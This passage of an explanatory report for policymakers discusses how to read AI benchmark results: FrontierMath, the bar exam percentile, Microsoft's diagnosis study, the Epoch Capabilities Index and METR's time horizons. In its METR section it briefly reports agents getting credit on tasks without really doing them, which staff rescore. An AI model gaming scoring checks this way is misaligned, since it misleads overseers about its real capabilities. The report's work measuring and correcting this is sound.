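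Scoring also loses information. FrontierMath gives one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise, so a near miss counts the same as no answer. The score also depends on the answer key. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch's June version addressed errors in 42% of them. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7. The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old scores were therefore more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how many problems each could solve.

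Testers also choose the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and carries out its actions. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%* (Buntz, 2026) gives the model's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, using the standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. OpenAI reports 99.9% with its own harness. It explains in a footnote that this harness changed two settings to match real-world use better, and that the changes did not specifically target the benchmark. The lower figure is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher one better indicates what customers could get from the model with OpenAI's software.

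OpenAI's table also reports each model's best score across effort settings, which control how much computation the model spends on a task. On an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scores 43 at low effort and 57 at maximum. An office that chooses low effort to save money won't get the performance reported in the table.

An average score hides how small a test is. Epoch has published two of the remaining 43 Tier 4 problems and tests models on the other 41, so a score of 97.6% means 40 problems solved out of 41. In OpenAI's table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8% and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scores 83.0%, a difference of two problems. If we treat the 41 problems as a sample from a larger set of similar ones, the margin of error on Fable's score is about ten percentage points either way.

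An adviser could tell a minister all this in two sentences: "GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of 41 very hard maths problems with answers that a computer can check. It also had to write full proofs for 68 important unsolved problems, with one try and a $300 budget for each, and it settled two."

### Construct validity

Even a carefully scored test may not measure the ability its makers say it measures. The degree to which it does is called construct validity. A person's height can be measured directly, but a capability such as mathematical reasoning can't, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. Researchers have to infer it from performance on tasks. If a test of "legal reasoning" uses questions whose answers appear in textbooks, a high score could come from reasoning or from memory, and the score alone can't show which.

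For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed language-model benchmark. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. About 22% did not define the ability they were testing, and almost half of the definitions given covered contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and at least 27% drew some of their questions from whatever material was readily available. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

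Questions chosen for convenience can distort a benchmark result in ways that are hard to spot. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a language model's score on them does not predict how well it will do with larger numbers.

They also judged GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, to be a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. Some of the rise in scores over the years probably came from contamination, meaning that test questions or close variants were in the models' training data. When other researchers wrote a new set of similar questions, scores dropped significantly. The scores are weaker evidence of "logical reasoning" in general. "Solves most grade-school word problems" is therefore a safer description than "can reason", and easier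 to understand.

The percentages in the review are approximate. Forty-six of the papers were each reviewed by two experts, who agreed only moderately well. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and these often make the news.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

Only about a third of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared AI with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of specified people on the same tasks. Journalists and officials want this comparison because "better than most lawyers" means more to them than "297 points".

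In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the test that most American law graduates must pass before they can practise. Illinois Tech, the university of one of the researchers who ran the exam, also put GPT-4 in the 90th percentile in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*. This means that it did better than about 90% of the people who took the test. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored in the 10th percentile.

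*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) examines the group behind GPT-4's 90th-percentile result. The percentile came from an approximate conversion based on people who took the Illinois exam in February. Many of them were retaking it after failing in July, and they score well below test-takers in general. Martínez kept GPT-4's score of 297 and compared it with other groups.

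| Compared with | Overall percentile | Percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th | not estimated |
| July test-takers | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The dispute was about GPT-4's rank, not its score of 297, which was enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam, as Tech Brew (2024) noted. The claim "GPT-4 would have passed the bar exam" was therefore much better supported than "GPT-4 beat 90% of lawyers", which nobody had tested. Even among people who had passed, GPT-4 ranked near the middle overall. The exam also has a construct validity problem, since it does not test whether a candidate can interview a client or run a case over several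 months.

GPT-4 is several generations old, and its 2023 rank is almost useless for judging the legal skills of a 2026 model. But it is still easy to make the same mistake in choosing a comparison group.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. The study appeared in *Science* the same day. The benchmark had two sets of cases, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports results for both.

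| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The doctors tested on the very hard cases were primary care physicians and general internists working alone, according to the Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (凤凰网, 2026). In a hospital, specialists or teams of doctors would usually handle such cases, and the study did not include them. So the system's 83% against the doctors' 36% does not show that it beats the doctors who would normally make these diagnoses.

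The aids made a large difference. An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reported that the system was four times as accurate as experienced physicians, who scored 19.9%. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the 21 American and British generalists in that test could not use search engines or textbooks, or consult colleagues. Doctors rarely work under those conditions, and the 2026 study improved the comparison by giving some doctors references.

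News outlets reported different ratios from the same results for Microsoft's diagnostic system. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, compared the system with doctors who had references, which makes it a little over twice as accurate. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) used a ratio that fits only the comparison with doctors who had no references. A Korean report, 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, had a subheading that gave 3.7 times for both rare diseases and emergencies, although the article itself gives 1.7 times for emergencies. The actual percentages take fewer words than an explanation of the ratios and are harder to misread.

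The study is still useful even though it didn't include specialists, because patients often see a generalist first and a lead of 33 percentage points on typical emergency cases is large. For a health ministry, that result is probably more relevant than the one on the famous hard cases. But EconoTimes notes that the simulations did not measure patients' outcomes. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital to compare the system's assessments of real patients with those of doctors.

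Readers also can't tell from a headline how much Microsoft's system contributed to the result. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 model reached 78.6% accuracy on its own, ordering tests at an estimated cost of $7,850 per case. At one setting, adding Microsoft's system mainly reduced the estimated cost, to $2,397 per case, while accuracy rose slightly to 79.9%.

### FrontierMath and the speed of saturation

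When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Later that year, GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in each of two runs, but not all the same ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that it solved 17% when counting problems that either run got right. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. By September, Astra had scored 97.6%.

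Some of the rise after GPT-5.4 Pro came from the corrected answer key, so the first and last scores in this series are not strictly comparable. But corrections to 19 problems cannot explain most of a rise from 5% to nearly 100%. A briefing in July 2025 could have said accurately that AI failed at almost all problems of this difficulty. Fourteen months later that statement was badly wrong, and a reader of an undated briefing could not have known it was out of date.

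OpenAI's role is another reason for caution, because it funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch held back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had benefited from this access, they should have done better on the 28, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the other 20. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign of an unfair advantage.

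A saturated benchmark can measure little further progress. Even if Astra became ten times better at mathematics, its Tier 4 score could rise by only 2.4 points. People also misread saturation, which is a property of the test, as mastery of the subject. Researchers can respond by writing a harder test, as Epoch did with the Erdős conjectures, or by linking many tests in an index.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

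Low scores need the same scrutiny as high ones. In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", which Wilson criticised for holding AI to a standard that people also fail. The paper tested so-called reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on four puzzles that the researchers could make steadily harder.

One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, even though they had room for more. Many commentators took the paper as proof that AI cannot reason.

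"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", a reply by Alex Lawsen, raised two problems with the test. First, the models had to list every move, but their output was limited to about 64,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). If each move takes about ten tokens, a 15-disk solution needs more than 300,000, so a model could not have written it out even if it knew how to solve the puzzle. When Lawsen instead asked models for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they could write one. Second, the test counted models as failing some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under strict rules, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat.

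Lawsen later said that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes. Its main objections were sound for the largest puzzles, so the design of the test did exaggerate the models' weaknesses. But the weaknesses were real, because the objections don't explain all the failures. A 10-disk solution needs only about 10,000 tokens by the same estimate, and models failed there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed a river crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

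In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They split the puzzle into single moves, gave the model the strategy, and chose each move by a vote among several of the model's answers. The result shows that the collapse in the Apple paper depended on the set-up, since a system built on a weaker kind of model solved a much larger puzzle. The model may still not have been able to plan the solution alone. An accurate summary of the Apple paper would be: "Reasoning models from early 2025 often made mistakes when they had to write out long puzzle solutions without tools."

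### The Stanford AI Index

Few officials have time to examine individual tests, so they rely on summaries. One of the best known is Stanford University's annual AI Index. The 2026 edition showed how uneven AI abilities are by contrasting the gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad with leading models' trouble reading analogue clocks. These two facts are more useful to a non-specialist than an average of the two scores.

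A familiar chart in the AI Index puts many benchmarks on one scale by setting human performance on each at 100%. The chart shows AI overtaking the human baseline on one test after another, but it omits the original scores. Suppose people score 90% on one test and AI scores 94.5%, while on a harder test people score 40% and AI scores 42%. Both results appear as 105% of human performance, although AI gets more than half the questions wrong on the harder test. The human baseline may also come from experts on one test and paid volunteers on another, so a line that crosses 100% does not mean that AI has overtaken people in general, or the people who do the work for a living.

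### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score based on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The benchmarks range from mathematics and coding to tests on paid freelance work. The method comes from the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch runs the index independently.

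Most models have taken only some of the tests, so a simple average would favor models that took the easy ones. Epoch instead uses item response theory, a method from school testing that can compare students who took different exams. Suppose models A and B both took an old test, and models B and C both took a new one. B's results on the two tests show how much harder the new one is, so A can be compared with C.

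Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a calculation that estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). The expected score is 50% when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and it rises towards 100% as capability increases, more quickly if the slope is steeper. Epoch first adjusts the raw scores so that random guessing earns zero. On a test with four options per question, a raw score of 70% becomes 60%, because it is 45 points above the 25% expected from guessing, out of a possible 75.

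The index's units have no everyday meaning, and Epoch AI itself calls an index value on its own "an abstract number". Epoch fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it could just as well have chosen 0 and 1. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* put GPT-6 Astra at 166. Calling it 11% more capable than GPT-5 would be meaningless, like calling a 20°C day twice as hot as a 10°C day.

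Converting points into expected benchmark scores makes them meaningful. Epoch gives an example with two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). The last row of the table below applies Epoch's formula to Astra's 166 points.

| Index value | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 59% | 72% |
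| 166 (GPT-6 Astra) | 84% | 99% |

An increase from 140 to 150 on the index corresponds to a gain of 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 47 on the other. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, two points behind Astra. The formula converts that gap to about two percentage points on WeirdML and less than one on ARC-AGI, so anyone writing a headline about Astra's "lead" would need to say how small it was.

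Equal steps on the index may not be equal steps in ability. The essay *General capability* compares the index with IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not really the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. In both cases, the statistical model determines the spacing between scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that capability rose in a straight line over time, although the calculation does not use dates. This is good evidence of steady progress on tests, but a different formula could have turned the same results into a curve.

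### What one number gains and loses

The index's main benefit is that it outlasts individual benchmarks. FrontierMath Tier 4 can no longer separate the best models, and a test from 2020 cannot separate any current ones, but the index can compare models from both periods through the tests that link them. It also makes large comparisons practical. *Frontier Lag* (2026) used it to measure how far the models in thousands of academic papers trailed the best available, which would be very difficult with a separate score for every test.

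The result does not depend much on the choice of tests. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the Epoch index with a measure built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Models that do well on one set of tests tend to do well on another. This supports the idea of a general ability to do well on benchmarks, but it cannot show that the ability carries over to work in an office or a hospital, because both measures consist of benchmarks.

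A single score also hides how uneven a model's abilities are. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. For a ministry that wants to modernise its computer systems, the software score is more relevant than the overall index, which Astra leads. Comparing models with people on a single scale is even harder. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and hardly better than guessing on doctoral-level science questions, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single number can rank people and models correctly on both tasks.

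Different indices can also rank different models first. OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and Epoch's index ranked it first that month. But in OpenAI's launch table, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind three Claude models, the highest of which, Fable 5.1, scored 65.7. Writing that "Astra ranks first on Epoch's index and fourth on Artificial Analysis's" gives readers a claim they can check.

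## Task length as a measure of capability

METR, the non-profit that ran the programmer trials, converts test results into human working time because most people understand hours better than a score such as 166 points on an index. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human expert working time, at which METR predicts that a system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 with a chart showing that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The chart became famous, and people drew so many wrong conclusions from it that MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI".

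### From stopwatch to curve

The calculation starts with a fixed set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result as a success or failure.

METR first pays people to do the tasks and records how long they take. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which reduces the influence of very slow attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the ordinary average is two and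 a half hours, but the geometric mean is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. Where METR has no reliable human time for a task, it generally uses an expert's estimate.

Next, an AI agent attempts every task, usually six or eight times. Staff look for runs in which the agent got credit without really doing the task, and rescore them.

METR then fits a curve that shows how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which can be written as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). Here t is the human time for a task, and METR chooses h and β so that the curve fits the agent's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2 whatever the value of β, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply success falls. Predicted success is 80% when (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so t = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

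The logistic curve depends on the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete a task. Doubling that time therefore lowers the odds of success by the same factor, whether it goes from 10 minutes to 20 or from five hours to ten.

### GPT-5 and the two-hour task

*tdko's Shortform* (2025), on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives METR's original August 2025 result for GPT-5 as a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) and an 80% time horizon of about 25 minutes. These two figures are enough to reconstruct the curve. At 25 minutes, (25/137)^β must equal 1/4, so β is about 0.81. The formula then gives the predicted success rate for a task of any length.

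| Time a human expert needs | Predicted success of GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 90% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. According to the curve, GPT-5 would fail a third of one-hour tasks and complete about a quarter of eight-hour ones. Saying "GPT-5 can do two-hour tasks" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the model handles one-hour tasks with ease and cannot do a full day's work.

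The curve also averages over tasks that may have little in common except their length. METR reports that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knows which of these groups a job belongs to can predict whether GPT-5 will succeed much better than by guessing.

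When METR updated its test to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of GPT-5's 50% time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes in METR's table to 214, although the model had not changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. For the update, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised another 53 and moved to different testing software. It attributes most of the changes in the estimates to the new tasks and to chance. Anyone who quotes a time horizon should therefore name the version of the test as well as the model.

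### What the hours don't mean

METR's Sydney Von Arx told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes her remark in a list of myths about the chart. METR itself has tried to correct the most common myths.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though many people take it to mean that the AI can work alone for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in well under an hour. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer. By METR's definition, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times.

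Others extend the result to every kind of work. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an early critique, faulted social media posts for making this leap, which METR's paper did not make. Time horizons vary widely between fields. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for tasks that require viewing and operating a computer screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a system with a two-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of one to three minutes on these tasks. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

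The human times also come from people who are experts in their field but new to the project. An employee who knows the project well would often be faster. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a system can do an experienced employee's day of work, much of which depends on earlier conversations and on knowing how the organisation does things.

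The most damaging mistake would be to treat the time horizon as a rule for delegation and hand over every task shorter than the stated length. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, because errors do serious harm or are hard to spot. Extending the GPT-5 curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish such figures, because measuring them would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths. Even a few broken tasks would ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, a perfect system would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero.

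News reports have also misread the trend. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The doubling is in the length of the tasks. If GPT-5's original horizon doubled and the curve kept its slope, predicted success would rise from 66% to 78% on one-hour tasks and from 26% to 39% on eight-hour tasks. Whether that makes a system "twice as good" depends on the use. The essay *General capability* points out that any success rate above zero would be transformative for a task such as making a scientific breakthrough.

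### Running out of long tasks

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each estimate. To calculate it, METR repeatedly draws new samples from the tasks and runs and refits the curve each time. The interval shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happened to be in the test.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
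| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first two rows are METR's figures from January 2026, and the last is from Cotra in March. Between those dates, METR corrected a calculation error that had raised recent models' results by up to a quarter. The upper end of the interval is about four times the lower end for GPT-5 and more than twelve times for Opus 4.6. Kwa wrote about an earlier estimate for Opus 4.5 that he had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

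The intervals widened because the models were solving most of the tasks. To locate the task length at which success drops to 50%, METR needs plenty of shorter and longer tasks, but it had only 31 that take a person eight hours or more. People had completed five of those under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of results can change the headline estimate. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a few public tasks about optimising machine-learning code, on which the model did extremely well. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them, and METR thought the high scores were probably genuine.

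A model's 50% time horizon can fall when the model succeeds on more tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, which under the logistic formula should be almost impossible for such a strong model. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. This is a good reason to quote both figures.

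In April 2026, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI "might be obsolete soon". On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". A journalist who quoted an exact figure above 16 hours would have been reporting a measurement that METR considered unreliable.

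### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examines public models' ability to do work that could speed up AI research and development. METR had added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

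On tasks that a computer can check, progress had not slowed. Relying on a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time in METR's first paper.

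The results were weaker where the work required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal does not mention this improvement in the article's introduction, which says that no model "cleared the bar" on judgement-heavy work.

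The gap probably comes from how developers train models. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest when a program can tell which attempts succeeded. METR's older tasks also had to be checkable by a program so that METR could score thousands of runs. The test therefore worked best for the kind of work that is also easiest to train models on, and "a week's work" would be a serious overstatement if readers applied it to choosing a research direction or advising a client. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks without a checkable answer to remain hard to establish.

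### Do the tasks resemble real work?

Critics had made a similar point before METR had its own figures on judgement. In *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer in January 2026, Nathan Witkin objected both to the conclusions people drew from the chart and to the tasks behind it. Real projects seldom come with complete instructions and an automatic test of success.

METR accepts much of this. Its original paper found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks, and performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of using an automatic score. Kwa adds that METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but might manage within a year or two, which could bias the selection. METR's main defence is that tests in other fields show similar exponential trends, though at different levels.

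Witkin replied in a comment at Transformer that these other tests have the same weaknesses, since many of their human completion times are guesses, the tasks are just as artificial, and AI companies tune their models for all of them. If so, the agreement between the tests is weaker evidence than it looks. The objection seems sound for ordinary office work, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds far shorter horizons in data on work inside OpenAI and Google. But the progress on well-specified software tasks is still real, and companies pay people to do many of them.

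A deeper objection is that a task isn't necessarily harder because it takes longer, as Deborah Raji, whose work on AI products that fail is discussed earlier in this report, told MIT Technology Review. Copying out a telephone directory takes longer than spotting the flaw in a proof, but it is easier. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* asks whether anyone could usefully describe the talent of Isaac Newton or James Watt by the length of task they could complete.

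On METR's own tasks, human time predicts AI success well, but this has not held for some other tasks. It was a poor predictor when METR tried tasks about understanding videos. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model could do it. Kwa wrote that he still did not know why. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which calculated time horizons for a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, recommends treating a time horizon as a summary of one benchmark, because it depends on the people and tasks used for comparison.

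### Whose hours?

Every time horizon depends on measurements of how long tasks take people, and METR has few of them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically make about four attempts at each task and that METR has no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 96 measured tasks, excluding the very short ones. Three quarters of these take less than 1.3 hours, which leaves about 24 longer ones.

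The measurements are also noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could really take two. The longest listed times are especially likely to be overestimates, which makes the best models look better than they are. METR's rough correction for this lowered the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a plausible range from no reduction to 60%.

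Other choices lower the estimated time horizons instead. METR ignores failed human attempts because its testers often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. But if someone works for six hours without finishing, the task may well take more than six hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with failed attempts included, and they rose by 28% to 47%.

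Another dispute is whether AI should have to meet a fixed success rate. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead compares models with human performance, and concludes that METR's fixed rates probably understate progress towards human level. It acknowledges that such estimates are very sensitive to the human data, and the figure in its title, about 845,000 years, is unsuitable for a briefing. But the figure illustrates how much a time horizon depends on the definition of success, and that not all of METR's choices make AI look more capable.

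### A firm trend and loose values

METR and its critics largely agree that the trend is more reliable than any single value. To see why, suppose every human time in the test is twice as long as it should be. A model listed at four minutes should then be at two, and one listed at 12 hours should be at six. Both listed values are badly wrong, but the second is 180 times the first before and after the correction, so the number of doublings between them doesn't change.

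In a check published on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler used METR's data to test how errors in the human times affect the results. An error as large as the typical difference between testers moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still change if METR gave the harder tasks to better testers, because those tasks would then look too short relative to the easy ones. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

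The choice of tasks affects the trend more than the human times do. For models since 2023, METR's doubling time was 165 days with the original tasks and 131 days with Time Horizon 1.1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two versions are not independent evidence because they share 155 tasks. Both show rapid exponential growth, but claims that progress has recently accelerated need more caution than claims that it has been fast.

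In an October 2026 re-analysis, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, examined whether equal steps on the chart mean equal gains in ability. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They instead estimated how difficulty changes with human time from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily overall, but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was little harder for an AI than a three-minute one. An improvement from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

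Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on tasks left out of the calculation better than METR's method did, on all 12 measures they used. The corrections mainly affect models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons between two and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to minutes, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's chart. The chart therefore seems to be a good record of growing ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian warn that another flat or steep stretch could appear among longer tasks, where nobody has yet measured the relationship.

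Extending the trend into the future is much riskier than describing the past. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a February 2026 analysis, Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable curves to the data. The curves matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. It is also unclear what a very long time horizon would mean. People who spend a year on a project talk to colleagues and get feedback from a manager, but Kwa noted in January that none of METR's tasks involved interacting with a person. A "one-year time horizon" could describe a system that needs a manager's regular advice or one that can work without it.

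### Has the unit helped?

Cotra calls the time horizon the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. She works at METR, but the public response supports her. Nguyen and Fithian report that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, the long-running trend in which the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling. They also credit the chart with encouraging calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. The International AI Safety Report uses it as a reference. However, this influence doesn't show that people understand the chart, because they could also be influenced by misreading it.

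Measuring AI by task length has probably helped people grasp how fast it is improving at software tasks. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes, and the best models of late 2026 have one of about a working week. That change is so large that errors by a factor of two hardly matter. A list of benchmark scores would not convey it, because scores approach the maximum on each test and start again near zero on the next.

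Task length has been less useful for explaining what a particular system can do, because "hours" already has a meaning in talk about work. A reader who hears that an AI has a 12-hour time horizon will naturally imagine it working through the day without help. Better definitions only partly solve this. Even *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a careful explainer for policy readers, introduces the time horizon as a measure of the "complexity" of tasks, although METR times tasks and does not rate their complexity.

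For decisions about a current system, success rates on tasks of a stated length are less likely to mislead than a time horizon. An adviser could write: "In METR's tests, GPT-5 was given self-contained software tasks that take an outside expert one and a half to three hours. It always completed about a third of them, never completed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest." This is longer than "a two-hour time horizon", but it doesn't depend on a fitted curve, and readers are unlikely to mistake it for how long the AI can work.

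## Scales and levels that rate AI against human abilities

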